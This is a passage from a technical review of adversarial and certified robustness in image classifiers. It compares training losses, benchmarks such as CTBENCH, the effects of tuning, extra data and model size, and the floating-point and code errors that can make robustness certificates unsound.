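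For robustness, they replace the exponentials with the ρ-margin loss and take the worst case over the ball. The result has a consistency guarantee but is hard to train with, so they bound it from above. Let Δ(x) be the vector of differences z_y − z_i for all the wrong classes. Since Φ_τ and the ρ-margin loss can change only at a limited rate, the worst-case loss is at most

L_smooth = Φ_τ( Σ_{i≠y} exp(−Δ_i(x)/ρ) ) + ν · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ‖Δ(x + δ) − Δ(x)‖₂,

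provided that ν is at least √(n − 1)/ρ. Like TRADES, this loss rewards correct predictions on clean images and penalises changes within the ball, but it measures the changes in logits instead of probabilities.

The guarantee is weaker than it first appears because it limits robust error by comparing the smooth loss with the minimum of the ρ-margin version, which the smooth loss may never reach. Frank and Niles-Weed's example also works against the smooth loss with two classes and τ = 1. The sum of the loss's two terms approaches its lowest possible value while the robust error stays at 1. The experiments used ρ = ν = 1, although the derivation requires ν to be at least 3 for ten classes and about 9.9 for a hundred. The theory that motivated this loss doesn't guarantee the trained networks' results.

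The comparison with TRADES is nevertheless careful. Mao, Mohri and Zhong took the TRADES results from Gowal and colleagues' 2020 work on adversarial training and followed its architectures and training procedure. They used no extra data and averaged three runs. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with TRADES, then with the smooth comp-sum loss at τ = 0.4. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, and SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

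| Dataset | Network | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 84.33 → 84.50 | 55.92 → 57.28 | 55.19 → 55.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.21 → 85.59 | 57.54 → 58.92 | 56.70 → 57.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.34 → 86.16 | 57.90 → 59.35 | 57.05 → 57.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 60.56 → 63.10 | 31.39 → 33.76 | 29.93 → 31.05 |
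| SVHN | WideResNet-34-20 | 93.03 → 93.98 | 61.01 → 62.97 | 57.84 → 58.13 |

The new loss did better in every comparison, but its lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was roughly half as large under AutoAttack as under PGD. On SVHN, the lead fell from 1.96 points to 0.29. The PGD attack already maximised the margin instead of cross-entropy, so switching an attack to a margin loss is not always enough to make an evaluation reliable.

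The remaining gains on CIFAR-10 are small compared with the sampling error of a single test set, but they appear in all three networks and are several times the variation between runs. Clean accuracy also rose, so the loss did not trade it for robustness. In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) report a similar advantage over TRADES for a related family of smooth losses and prove that the TRADES loss lacks this kind of consistency in general.

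### How much the loss still matters

Recent gains at equal architecture and data are also small, and they come as much from changes to the training procedure or the network as from new loss formulas. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) concerns fast adversarial training, which uses far fewer attack steps to save computation. Such training can suddenly collapse, leaving a network that resists the weak attack used in training but not a stronger one. The paper's basic method collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

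The paper's method scored 0.46 points higher than LIET, which the paper calls the strongest published fast method, and 0.35 points higher than NuAT. Since NuAT scored higher than LIET, 0.35 is the fairer measure of progress. The paper took its baseline results from an existing benchmark instead of retraining the models. A slower method that uses multi-step attacks and averaged weights still did better.

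*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) changes the network's activations rather than the loss. On a WideResNet-34-10, it had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the add-ons compared when combined with standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART. With standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18, it raised worst-case accuracy by 4.99 points over a set of older attacks that did not include AutoAttack. The method also alters how gradients flow, as did MeanSparse, whose apparent gain disappeared under an adaptive attack.

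Model size and data affect robust accuracy more than the choice of loss does. In the comparison above, replacing TRADES with the smooth comp-sum loss gained 0.6 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, while keeping TRADES but enlarging the network from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 gained 1.9. Training with extra photographs brought Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 to 65.87%, as listed by Croce and colleagues, which is 8.8 points above its average without them. From these figures, a shortage of data looks like a bigger cause of the gap between clean and robust accuracy than uncalibrated losses, which Awasthi, Frank and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation.

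A better loss can still make up for a smaller network. A WideResNet-34-20 trained with the smooth comp-sum loss scored 57.41%, slightly above the 57.05% of a WideResNet-70-16 trained with TRADES. The leaderboard ranks in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also support this. A WideResNet-28-10 that Cui and colleagues trained with IKL, a revised form of the Kullback–Leibler loss, ranked fourth on CIFAR-100, where the leader was a WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-10 it ranked ninth, behind Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger record network.

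## How tuning, extra data and model size change the rankings

Most comparisons of training losses use one network per loss, with settings the researchers chose. The accuracies depend on the loss, those settings, the training images and the size of the network. Several recent studies measure how much each of these matters.

### Why one pair of accuracies cannot rank two methods

Nearly every training method has a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the slack p in CLL or the weight w in MTL-IBP. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. A method's Pareto front contains the results that none of its other results dominates. Suppose two invented methods, A and B, have these fronts (clean / certified accuracy, in per cent):

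| Tuned for | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82 / 60 | 80 / 58 |
| A balance of the two | 78 / 62 | 77 / 63 |
| Certified accuracy | 72 / 63 | 73 / 66 |

A dominates B if both inventors tune for clean accuracy, and B dominates A if both tune for certified accuracy. If A's inventor publishes 82% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and B's publishes 73% and 66%, neither result dominates. The two methods' trade-off curves cross, so A is the better choice for a user who needs about 80% clean accuracy, and B is better for one who needs 65% certified accuracy.

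Published results come from models tuned for different goals. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the CTBENCH study tuned for certified accuracy alone, while the MTL-IBP paper tuned for the sum of standard and certified accuracy. Most other papers on certified training do not state their tuning goal.

### CTBENCH: the same code and tuning for every method

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH because papers on ℓ∞ certified training usually copied their baseline results from earlier papers, which had used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. They put six certified-training methods into one library: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS and STAPS. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small boxes. All six use the CNN7 architecture, the same verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and one fixed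 random seed, whereas earlier papers had reported the best of three seeds.

The library also corrects two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. One made results depend on how the code split a batch to fit it into memory. The other prevented researchers from mixing the clean loss with the robust loss, and mixing them helped at small radii.

Mao and colleagues then tuned each method by grid search, which tries combinations from a fixed list of values. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this took up to 250 runs. The table shows how much higher the certified accuracy of the best newer method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) was than that of plain IBP, first in the original papers and then in CTBENCH.

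| Benchmark (ℓ∞) | IBP: published → CTBENCH | Best newer method: published → CTBENCH | Lead in points: published → CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% → 98.26% | 98.39% → 98.52% | 0.44 → 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% → 93.80% | 93.62% → 93.95% | 0.52 → 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% → 55.99% | 63.24% → 64.41% | 10.39 → 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% → 35.28% | 35.44% → 35.41% | 0.47 → 0.13 |
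| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% → 19.82% | 26.09% → 27.73% | 8.22 → 7.91 |

At the larger radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the newer losses' lead over IBP shrank by about 70%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99% certified accuracy over three seeds and MTL-IBP averaged 35.23%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18, so the remaining difference could be chance. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the newer losses kept most of their lead and clearly certify more images than IBP.

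Tuning seems to have mattered more than the corrected code, at least in the one case where Mao and colleagues separated them. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's certified accuracy with its published settings was 93.10% in the original paper and 93.18% in the new library. Tuning raised it to 93.80%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy varied between 54.11% and 55.99% when only the strength of the penalty on large network weights changed.

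The choice between two strong verifiers hardly matters. Mao and colleagues ran two on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the results differed for 15 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

The certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. At 2/255, 4,311 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were certified by all six methods and 2,350 by none. If the methods' failures were independent, the expected counts would be 507 and 35. The methods therefore differ on only about a third of the test set.

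CTBENCH still reports only one point per method on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, four of the six methods had higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy than in their published results. CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy, for example, rose from 53.97% to 57.11%, while its clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60%. Some of these gains may just come from choosing a different point on the same trade-off curve.

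### Searching for whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues searched for the fronts directly. For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 trials, 100 from each of three random seeds. Each trial trained a network with a different combination of settings, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the training radius and the method's own trade-off weight. After ten random trials, a statistical model predicted clean and certified accuracy for untried settings, and the search then tried those predicted to extend the front most. The search targeted only networks accurate enough to be useful, which on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 meant at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

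Running a complete verifier on every trial would take too long, so the search uses the accuracy that IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN can certify as a proxy. The complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, checks only a selection of the best networks at the end, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

At 8/255, the proxy ranks the networks on each front almost as the full verifier does (rank correlations of 0.84 or more), but for MTL-IBP at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. CTBENCH's networks show that a check that takes little compute can reverse a ranking at this radius. CROWN-IBP bounds certified 54.57% of images for the network trained with IBP and 23.31% for the one trained with MTL-IBP, while the complete verifier certified 55.99% and 64.41%. Kaulen and colleagues' proxy is tighter because it includes full CROWN, but the search may still have missed good MTL-IBP networks.

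The table compares CTBENCH's results with those of networks that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts for this comparison. Each cell gives clean / certified accuracy in per cent, with CTBENCH first.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 → 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 → 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 → 32.12 / 21.60 |
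| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 → 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 → 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 → 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 → 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 → 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 → 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 → 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 → 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 → 39.75 / 30.67 |

CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, improved most at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues report a gain of nearly 6 points in clean accuracy over the best earlier result, though their appendix gives slightly different figures. There, clean accuracy rose by 5.3 points and certified accuracy by 5.9 compared with the original paper, and by 8.7 and 3.8 points compared with CTBENCH. The improved network kept more than half of the loss weight on clean images until the end of training. Later work had dropped the clean-image term from CROWN-IBP and IBP, but both methods did better with it.

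SABR's result on TinyImageNet shows how one untested setting can distort a ranking. In CTBENCH, SABR's certified accuracy was 6.8 points below MTL-IBP's. Mao and colleagues had mostly kept the published box sizes for SABR, and on TinyImageNet they used 0.4 of the full radius. Kaulen and colleagues searched values down to 0.001, and the best networks used 0.001 or 0.002, together with attacks well beyond the test radius. SABR's highest certified accuracy rose to 28.86%, 1.8 points below MTL-IBP's, with slightly higher clean accuracy.

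On TinyImageNet, SABR has higher clean accuracy (42.10%, against 39.75% for MTL-IBP) and MTL-IBP has higher certified accuracy (30.67% against 27.42%), so the better choice depends on which matters more to the user. Kaulen and colleagues see the same pattern on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but the evidence there supports only SABR's advantage in clean accuracy. One SABR network, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, beats the MTL-IBP network with the highest clean accuracy on both measures (81.54% and 62.82%). MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 64.61% and SABR's is 64.49%, a difference of 12 images. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference from earlier results as significant only above 0.5 points.

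At a radius of 8/255, the differences between methods are modest. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP had 5.8 points more clean accuracy than IBP at about 35% certified accuracy. With both methods tuned, the gap is 1.6 points: MTL-IBP reaches 54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy, and IBP reaches 52.59% and 35.09%. If certified accuracy is allowed to fall to about 28.5%, plain IBP has higher clean accuracy than SABR (62.20% against 59.12%). New losses have brought little progress at this radius since IBP training appeared in 2018.

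The search trains each combination only once, so some settings reach the front by luck. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings at 2/255 with three seeds, some of them dominated others. A researcher who already has good settings may not need the full search. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, varying only the trade-off weight around the published settings produced a competitive front, though the full search beat parts of it at 2/255.

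### Tuning on the test set

The main experiments, like most earlier work on certified training, choose settings by their accuracy on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 by repeating the search with a validation set, a random 20% of the training images, and then measuring the chosen networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set always dominated those tuned on validation images at 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance.

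However, the experiment also reduced the training set from 50,000 images to 40,000, because the rest were set aside for validation, and a smaller training set lowers certified accuracy by itself. Kaulen and colleagues describe no control for this, such as retraining on all 50,000 images once the settings were fixed. Other researchers measured a gain of 5 points per doubling of the training data for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, losing a fifth of the images would lower certified accuracy by about 1.6 points. Networks trained with IBP may respond differently, but the smaller training set could plausibly account for much of the gap.

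Choosing settings on the test set must inflate results to some degree, and it is bad practice however small the effect. The inflation is probably no more than about one percentage point, because each accuracy has a sampling error of around half a point and all the networks are tested on the same images. A fair test of the effect would train every network on the same 40,000 images and vary only the set used to choose between them.

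### What the evaluation costs

With a 1,000-second limit, verifying the selected networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR, while the searches took 237 and 227 hours. With a 100-second limit, verification took 208 and 227 hours. Kaulen and colleagues call this a more than tenfold reduction, but by their own figures it is six- to sevenfold.

The shorter time limit lowered certified accuracy slightly but left nearly the same networks on the fronts. On TinyImageNet, keeping nearly the same networks required a limit of 250 seconds, which cut verification from 208 to 119 hours for MTL-IBP and from 888 to 445 hours for SABR. Cutting the number of trials did more harm, since the area under SABR's front on TinyImageNet still grew by 7% between the 50th and the 75th trial of each seed. A group with little computing power would therefore do better to shorten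 the time limit first.

### How certified accuracy grows with the training set

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of dataset size by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained on smaller subsets for proportionally more epochs, so the computation stayed the same. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 rose by about 5 points with each doubling of the data. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

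Without data augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network of fully connected layers reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. The networks therefore have enough capacity, and the difficulty is generalising robustly from 50,000 examples.

Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can be hard to learn even when an ordinary one is easy to learn. In their example, all but one of the input entries are 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last entry is tiny, and its sign also indicates the label. An ordinary classifier can simply use that sign. An attacker can erase the sign, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, and the number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the number of entries.

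CIFAR-10 has the same property to a lesser degree. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network had 9% certified accuracy, no better than guessing.

### Generated images and larger networks

CIFAR has a fixed number of real photographs, so researchers add images generated by diffusion models. The table compares BRONet and LipNeXt with and without these images, using the figures that Hu and colleagues list. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii 36/255 and 108/255, in per cent.

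| Network (parameters) | Generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (68 million) | No | 81.6 / 70.6 / 42.5 | 54.3 / 40.2 / 20.3 |
| BRONet (68 million) | Yes | 87.2 / 78.3 / 54.5 | 61.6 / 49.1 / 27.2 |
| LipNeXt (256 million) | No | 85.0 / 73.2 / 43.3 | 57.4 / 44.1 / 22.2 |
| LipNeXt (256 million) | Yes | 88.2 / 79.2 / 54.9 | 62.1 / 51.2 / 27.5 |
| LipNeXt (512 million) | Yes | 92.7 / 81.7 / 55.8 | 63.6 / 55.2 / 28.3 |

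On CIFAR-10, adding generated images to the training data raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 7.7 points for BRONet and 6.0 for LipNeXt, and at 108/255 by about 12 points for both. Clean accuracy also rose, so the networks did not just trade clean accuracy for robustness. Hu and colleagues took the BRONet results from another paper, so the runs being compared may differ in more than the data.

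Generated images also changed which design looks best. AOL led on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 with 49.0% when no design used them. All the designs listed with generated images exceed 52% at that radius, but AOL is not among them. At 36/255, BRONet with generated images beats LipNeXt without them by 5.1 points, but LipNeXt is ahead when both have the same data.

LipNeXt's generated images come from an earlier project that, according to Prach and Lampert, made a million images and filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images. A network trained on them therefore benefits indirectly from far more data than CIFAR-10. Even so, generated images seem to help less than real ones. A million extra images would make the training set 21 times as large, which is about 4.4 doublings. At 5 points per doubling, that would add 22 points, but LipNeXt gained only 6. Part of the shortfall may come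 from network size, since Prach and Lampert found that gains from generated images shrink if the network does not grow.

The benefit of a larger model also depends on extra data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With generated images, doubling the network to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100, but added less than a point at 72/255 and 108/255.

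In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained four older designs with up to ten million extra generated images, and all four improved. On CIFAR-10, a network of LOT layers reached 69.05% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255, 3.95 points above the previous best published result. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, SortNet's record rose by only 1.39 points, to 41.78%. On CIFAR-100, SortNet went from 9.2% to 17.28% and a GloRo network from 36.41% to 38.9%.

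### Compared with the gain from a new loss

The table lists these effects alongside two of the better-controlled loss comparisons, all for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm. Entries are changes in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | At 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLL instead of GloRo, 4C3F network | +1.8 | +4.3 |
| Logit annealing instead of cross-entropy, BRO network | +1.3 | +3.4 |
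| LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters, no generated images | +2.0 | −2.6 |
| LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters, with generated images | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| Twice as many real images | about +5 | – |
| Generated images, LipNeXt with 256 million parameters | +6.0 | +11.6 |
| Generated images, BRONet | +7.7 | +12.0 |

On this benchmark, adding generated images improves results about three to six times as much as a new loss does. However, a better loss is very easy to adopt, and at 108/255 it helps more than a larger network. In ℓ∞, a new loss can help more than generated images. The mixed loss for ℓ∞-distance nets added 6.8 points at 8/255, about five times what generated images added to SortNet's record.

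Comparing two losses is therefore informative only if both networks are similar in size, use the same training data and are tuned with equal care. Even then, the result may not hold for a larger training set. When Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet on the original CIFAR-10 images, removing dropout, which limits overfitting by switching off random neurons, lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44%. With generated images, removing it raised certified accuracy from 41.32% to 41.78%. Losses also differ in how strongly they limit overfitting, so more data could change their ranking too.

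## Errors in the certificates themselves

The proofs behind certified accuracy assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so a single operation can be wrong by one part in about 17 million. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.34 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that rounding affects both the network's logits and the certifier's own arithmetic. Rounding errors and programming mistakes can each make a certifier unsound, and certified accuracy is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on robust accuracy.

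### The flaws in GloRo's code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about code. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original changes the predicted class, provided the network runs in exact arithmetic. They also found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues had released for GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class.

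One flaw is in the power iteration that estimates each layer's norm. After every round, the code rescales a vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. If the layer's weights are so small that the vector's length is below 10⁻⁹, the vector shrinks every round and the estimate comes out too low.

Tobler and colleagues exploited a flaw in GloRo's certification code using an MNIST network with no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the predictions and the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. The code then reported 98.42% certified accuracy at ε = 1.58, close to the network's clean accuracy of 98.45%. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 13.2%. The best genuine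 result at this radius in Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison was 63.4%.

The second flaw is that the code mishandles ties. When it computes the "not certified" logit, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it leaves out every class that shares the highest logit. If all the logits are equal, no class remains and the code certifies the image at any radius, even though the image lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third flaw is that extremely small weights can make the computed Lipschitz constant round to zero, and the code then also certifies every image.

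Networks trained in the usual way hardly trigger these flaws. Tobler and colleagues ran both certifiers on the same networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Their certifier gave a lower certified accuracy than GloRo's, by 0.01, 0.22 and 0.03 points respectively. Some of that difference may arise because the verified bounds are conservative.

### Bounding a norm from above

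Power iteration underestimates the norm even when implemented correctly. For example, if a one-layer network's weight matrix has 3 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its logits are 3x₁ and 2x₂, and its norm is 3. If power iteration starts from the vector (0.1, 1), each round multiplies the first entry by 9 and the second by 4, and the estimate rises slowly towards 3.

At the input (1, 0), the logits are 3 and 0, so the margin is 3. The true norm is also 3, so the correct certified radius is 3/(√2 × 3) = 0.71. After two rounds, the estimated norm is 2.24, which gives a radius of 0.95. This certificate is false because the logits tie at (0.31, 0.46), which is 0.83 away from the input. If the iteration started at (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 2 no matter how many rounds it ran.

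Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Start with A₀ = W and repeatedly compute

A_k = A_{k−1}ᵀ A_{k−1}.

Each step squares the norm. A matrix's norm is never larger than its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so after n steps

‖W‖ ≤ ‖A_n‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 3.014 |
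| 3 | 2.61 | 3.0003 |

Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certified radius too small, so some certificates are lost but the rest remain valid. To rule out rounding errors, Tobler and colleagues computed with exact fractions, shortened them after each step, and added the resulting error to the bound. This took 19 hours for their CIFAR-10 network. Murray ran the matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic, with a proved bound on their rounding error, and got nearly the same norms in 19.5 seconds.

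### Truncated series and 16-bit arithmetic

Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers need no norm estimates, but the layers may be only approximately 1-Lipschitz. SOC layers, for example, replace a matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series. For a rotation by one radian, stopping at the squared term gives a layer that lengthens vectors by 11.8%. Stopping at the fifth-power term reduces the error to 0.09%, or 1.8% over twenty such layers.

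Lai and colleagues report that earlier work had found possible violations of the Lipschitz bound in SOC for this reason. They found a related problem in LOT layers, which use Newton's method to approximate a matrix square root. A LOT layer became non-orthogonal when its starting weights were changed from the identity to a common random scheme, and 64-bit arithmetic did not prevent such failures. A safer certifier would compute an upper bound on each finished layer's norm instead of assuming the norm is 1.

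The same remedy applies to LipNeXt, whose 16-bit training Brau and colleagues flag as a concern. Training in 16 bits does not by itself make the certificates wrong, because they depend only on the final weights. Running the finished network in 16 bits is riskier, because rounding then affects every logit.

### How rounding breaks a Lipschitz certificate

Strictly speaking, a network run in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. A tiny change to an input can make a value round to a different number, so the output jumps instead of changing gradually. The bounds are usually loose, however, so they might still hold despite the rounding. Murray tested this possibility on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained.

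Murray searched near the decision boundary and found false certificates for all three. The radii of these certificates were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, far too small to matter in practice, but reached 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. At the standard radii, attacks on every certified test image revealed no false certificates in the 32-bit networks.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic and leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged, but in 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a large number rounds off the last digits of the signal. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but attacks succeeded on 24 of the 9,549 certified images. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks let attacks succeed on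 2.5% and 7.9% of certified images.

Murray's repair certifies an image only if, for every rival class i,

z_y − z_i − K_yi·ε − E_i > 0,

where K_yi is the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference. E_i bounds the effect of rounding on that difference, both at the image and anywhere in the ball. Running the network once more in 64-bit arithmetic shows how large some of the rounding errors really are, which allows a smaller E_i. The table shows the cost in certified accuracy.

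| Network and ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case E | E reduced by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The attacks had found no false certificates on CIFAR-10, so the large drop there reflects how conservative the repair is. The error bound grows with the norm of the image vector, which for CIFAR-10 is about 200 times the radius. The certifier can't yet check BRONet or LipNeXt because it handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

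### Smoothing and complete verifiers

Randomized smoothing assumes that noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the votes at one image are evidence about the votes at the other. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that rounding can break this assumption. Adding noise to a number rounds off the noise's last digits, and a classifier can detect the rounding.

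On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0516 to 8.24 gives 8.29, and subtracting 8.24 and adding it back returns 8.29. Adding the same noise to 0 gives 0.0516, but subtracting 8.24 and adding it back then returns 0.05. A classifier can therefore recognise noisy copies of 8.24 by checking whether these two operations leave the number unchanged.

Voráček and Hein built such a classifier for a pixel of brightness 210/255. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around that value, but the smoothed prediction changed at 0, which is 0.82 away. They then applied the idea to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they sorted into two classes. Smoothing certified every image at radius 3, but each had an adversarial example within distance 1.

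The repair rounds noisy pixels to whole brightness steps and draws these rounded values directly, using random integers and precomputed probabilities. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it changed the certified accuracy of an ordinary smoothed network by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two images. When the same noise was reused for all images, certification took 9.87 seconds per image with the repair and 9.82 seconds without it.

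Complete verifiers have similar problems. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates by adjusting an image's brightness until it lay almost exactly ε from the decision boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unaltered MNIST test images. They changed each image in small steps until the predicted label changed, then tested whether the verifier would certify exactly that distance. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 cases (15.8%) on an ordinarily trained network, and Beta-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a network with a single hidden neuron. Their attacks on smoothing succeeded up to 21% of the time.

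Those rates probably overstate the verifiers' errors, because Jin and colleagues also measured the distances in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they repeated the test on linear MNIST classifiers with a guaranteed upper bound on each distance, the highest success rate fell from 23.24% to 0.16%.

Subtracting a small constant from every radius is unsafe because the rounding error grows with the size of the values and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value. When they used it to compute the radii of random linear classifiers, no attack succeeded.

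Accounting for the network's own rounding can reduce certified accuracy much more. Murray modified GPUPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds, to allow for most 32-bit rounding, and certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. With 64-bit arithmetic, it did not fall. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, the verifier behind many of the ℓ∞ results, assumes exact arithmetic in the network and in its own calculations.

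### Which errors affect published scores

The dramatic failures all involve networks built or altered to fool a certifier. These failures matter to anyone who accepts a network and its certificates from an untrusted source. On normally trained networks, the only measured effect on a benchmark score is a difference of up to 0.22 points between GloRo's code and the verified certifier.

The likely effect of rounding at a standard radius can be estimated from how quickly certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls from 73.2% to 58.8% between radii 36/255 and 72/255, or about one point per 0.01 of radius. At that rate, an error of 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the radius would affect about 0.02 images out of 10,000. An error of 0.009, the largest radius in Murray's 16-bit search, would shift the score by about 0.9 points, which is more than the gap between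 some competing methods. There seems to be no published measurement of this effect for LipNeXt.

Stopping power iteration early or truncating a series can inflate a score more than rounding does, because the resulting errors multiply from layer to layer. The amount of inflation depends on how many iterations or terms the final evaluation uses.

### Attacking the certified images

If a deterministic certificate is sound, no attack within its radius can succeed. Running a standard attack on the certified images tests this. If even one attack succeeds, there is an error in the certifier, the attack code or the scale of the pixel values. The results have to be compared image by image, because a network with 60% certified accuracy and 65% accuracy under attack looks consistent even if attacks broke some of the certified images.

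Rounding can also cause false alarms by pushing an attacked image just outside the ball. Murray avoided this on CIFAR-10 by shrinking the attack radius by one part in 100,000 and computing every distance exactly. The certifier approved 46.1% of the 10,000 predictions, attacks changed 33.4%, and the other 20.5% remained undecided.

This check would have immediately exposed the MNIST network with 98.42% certified accuracy. It misses errors as small as 32-bit rounding errors, and it misses GloRo's tie flaw unless a test image produces equal logits. A loose bound can also hide a bug. If a bug halved a product of layer norms as loose as the one Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, it would double the certified radii and inflate certified accuracy, but every certificate would still be true. For smoothing, the attack has to change the majority vote, and the stated failure probability allows an occasional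 false certificate.

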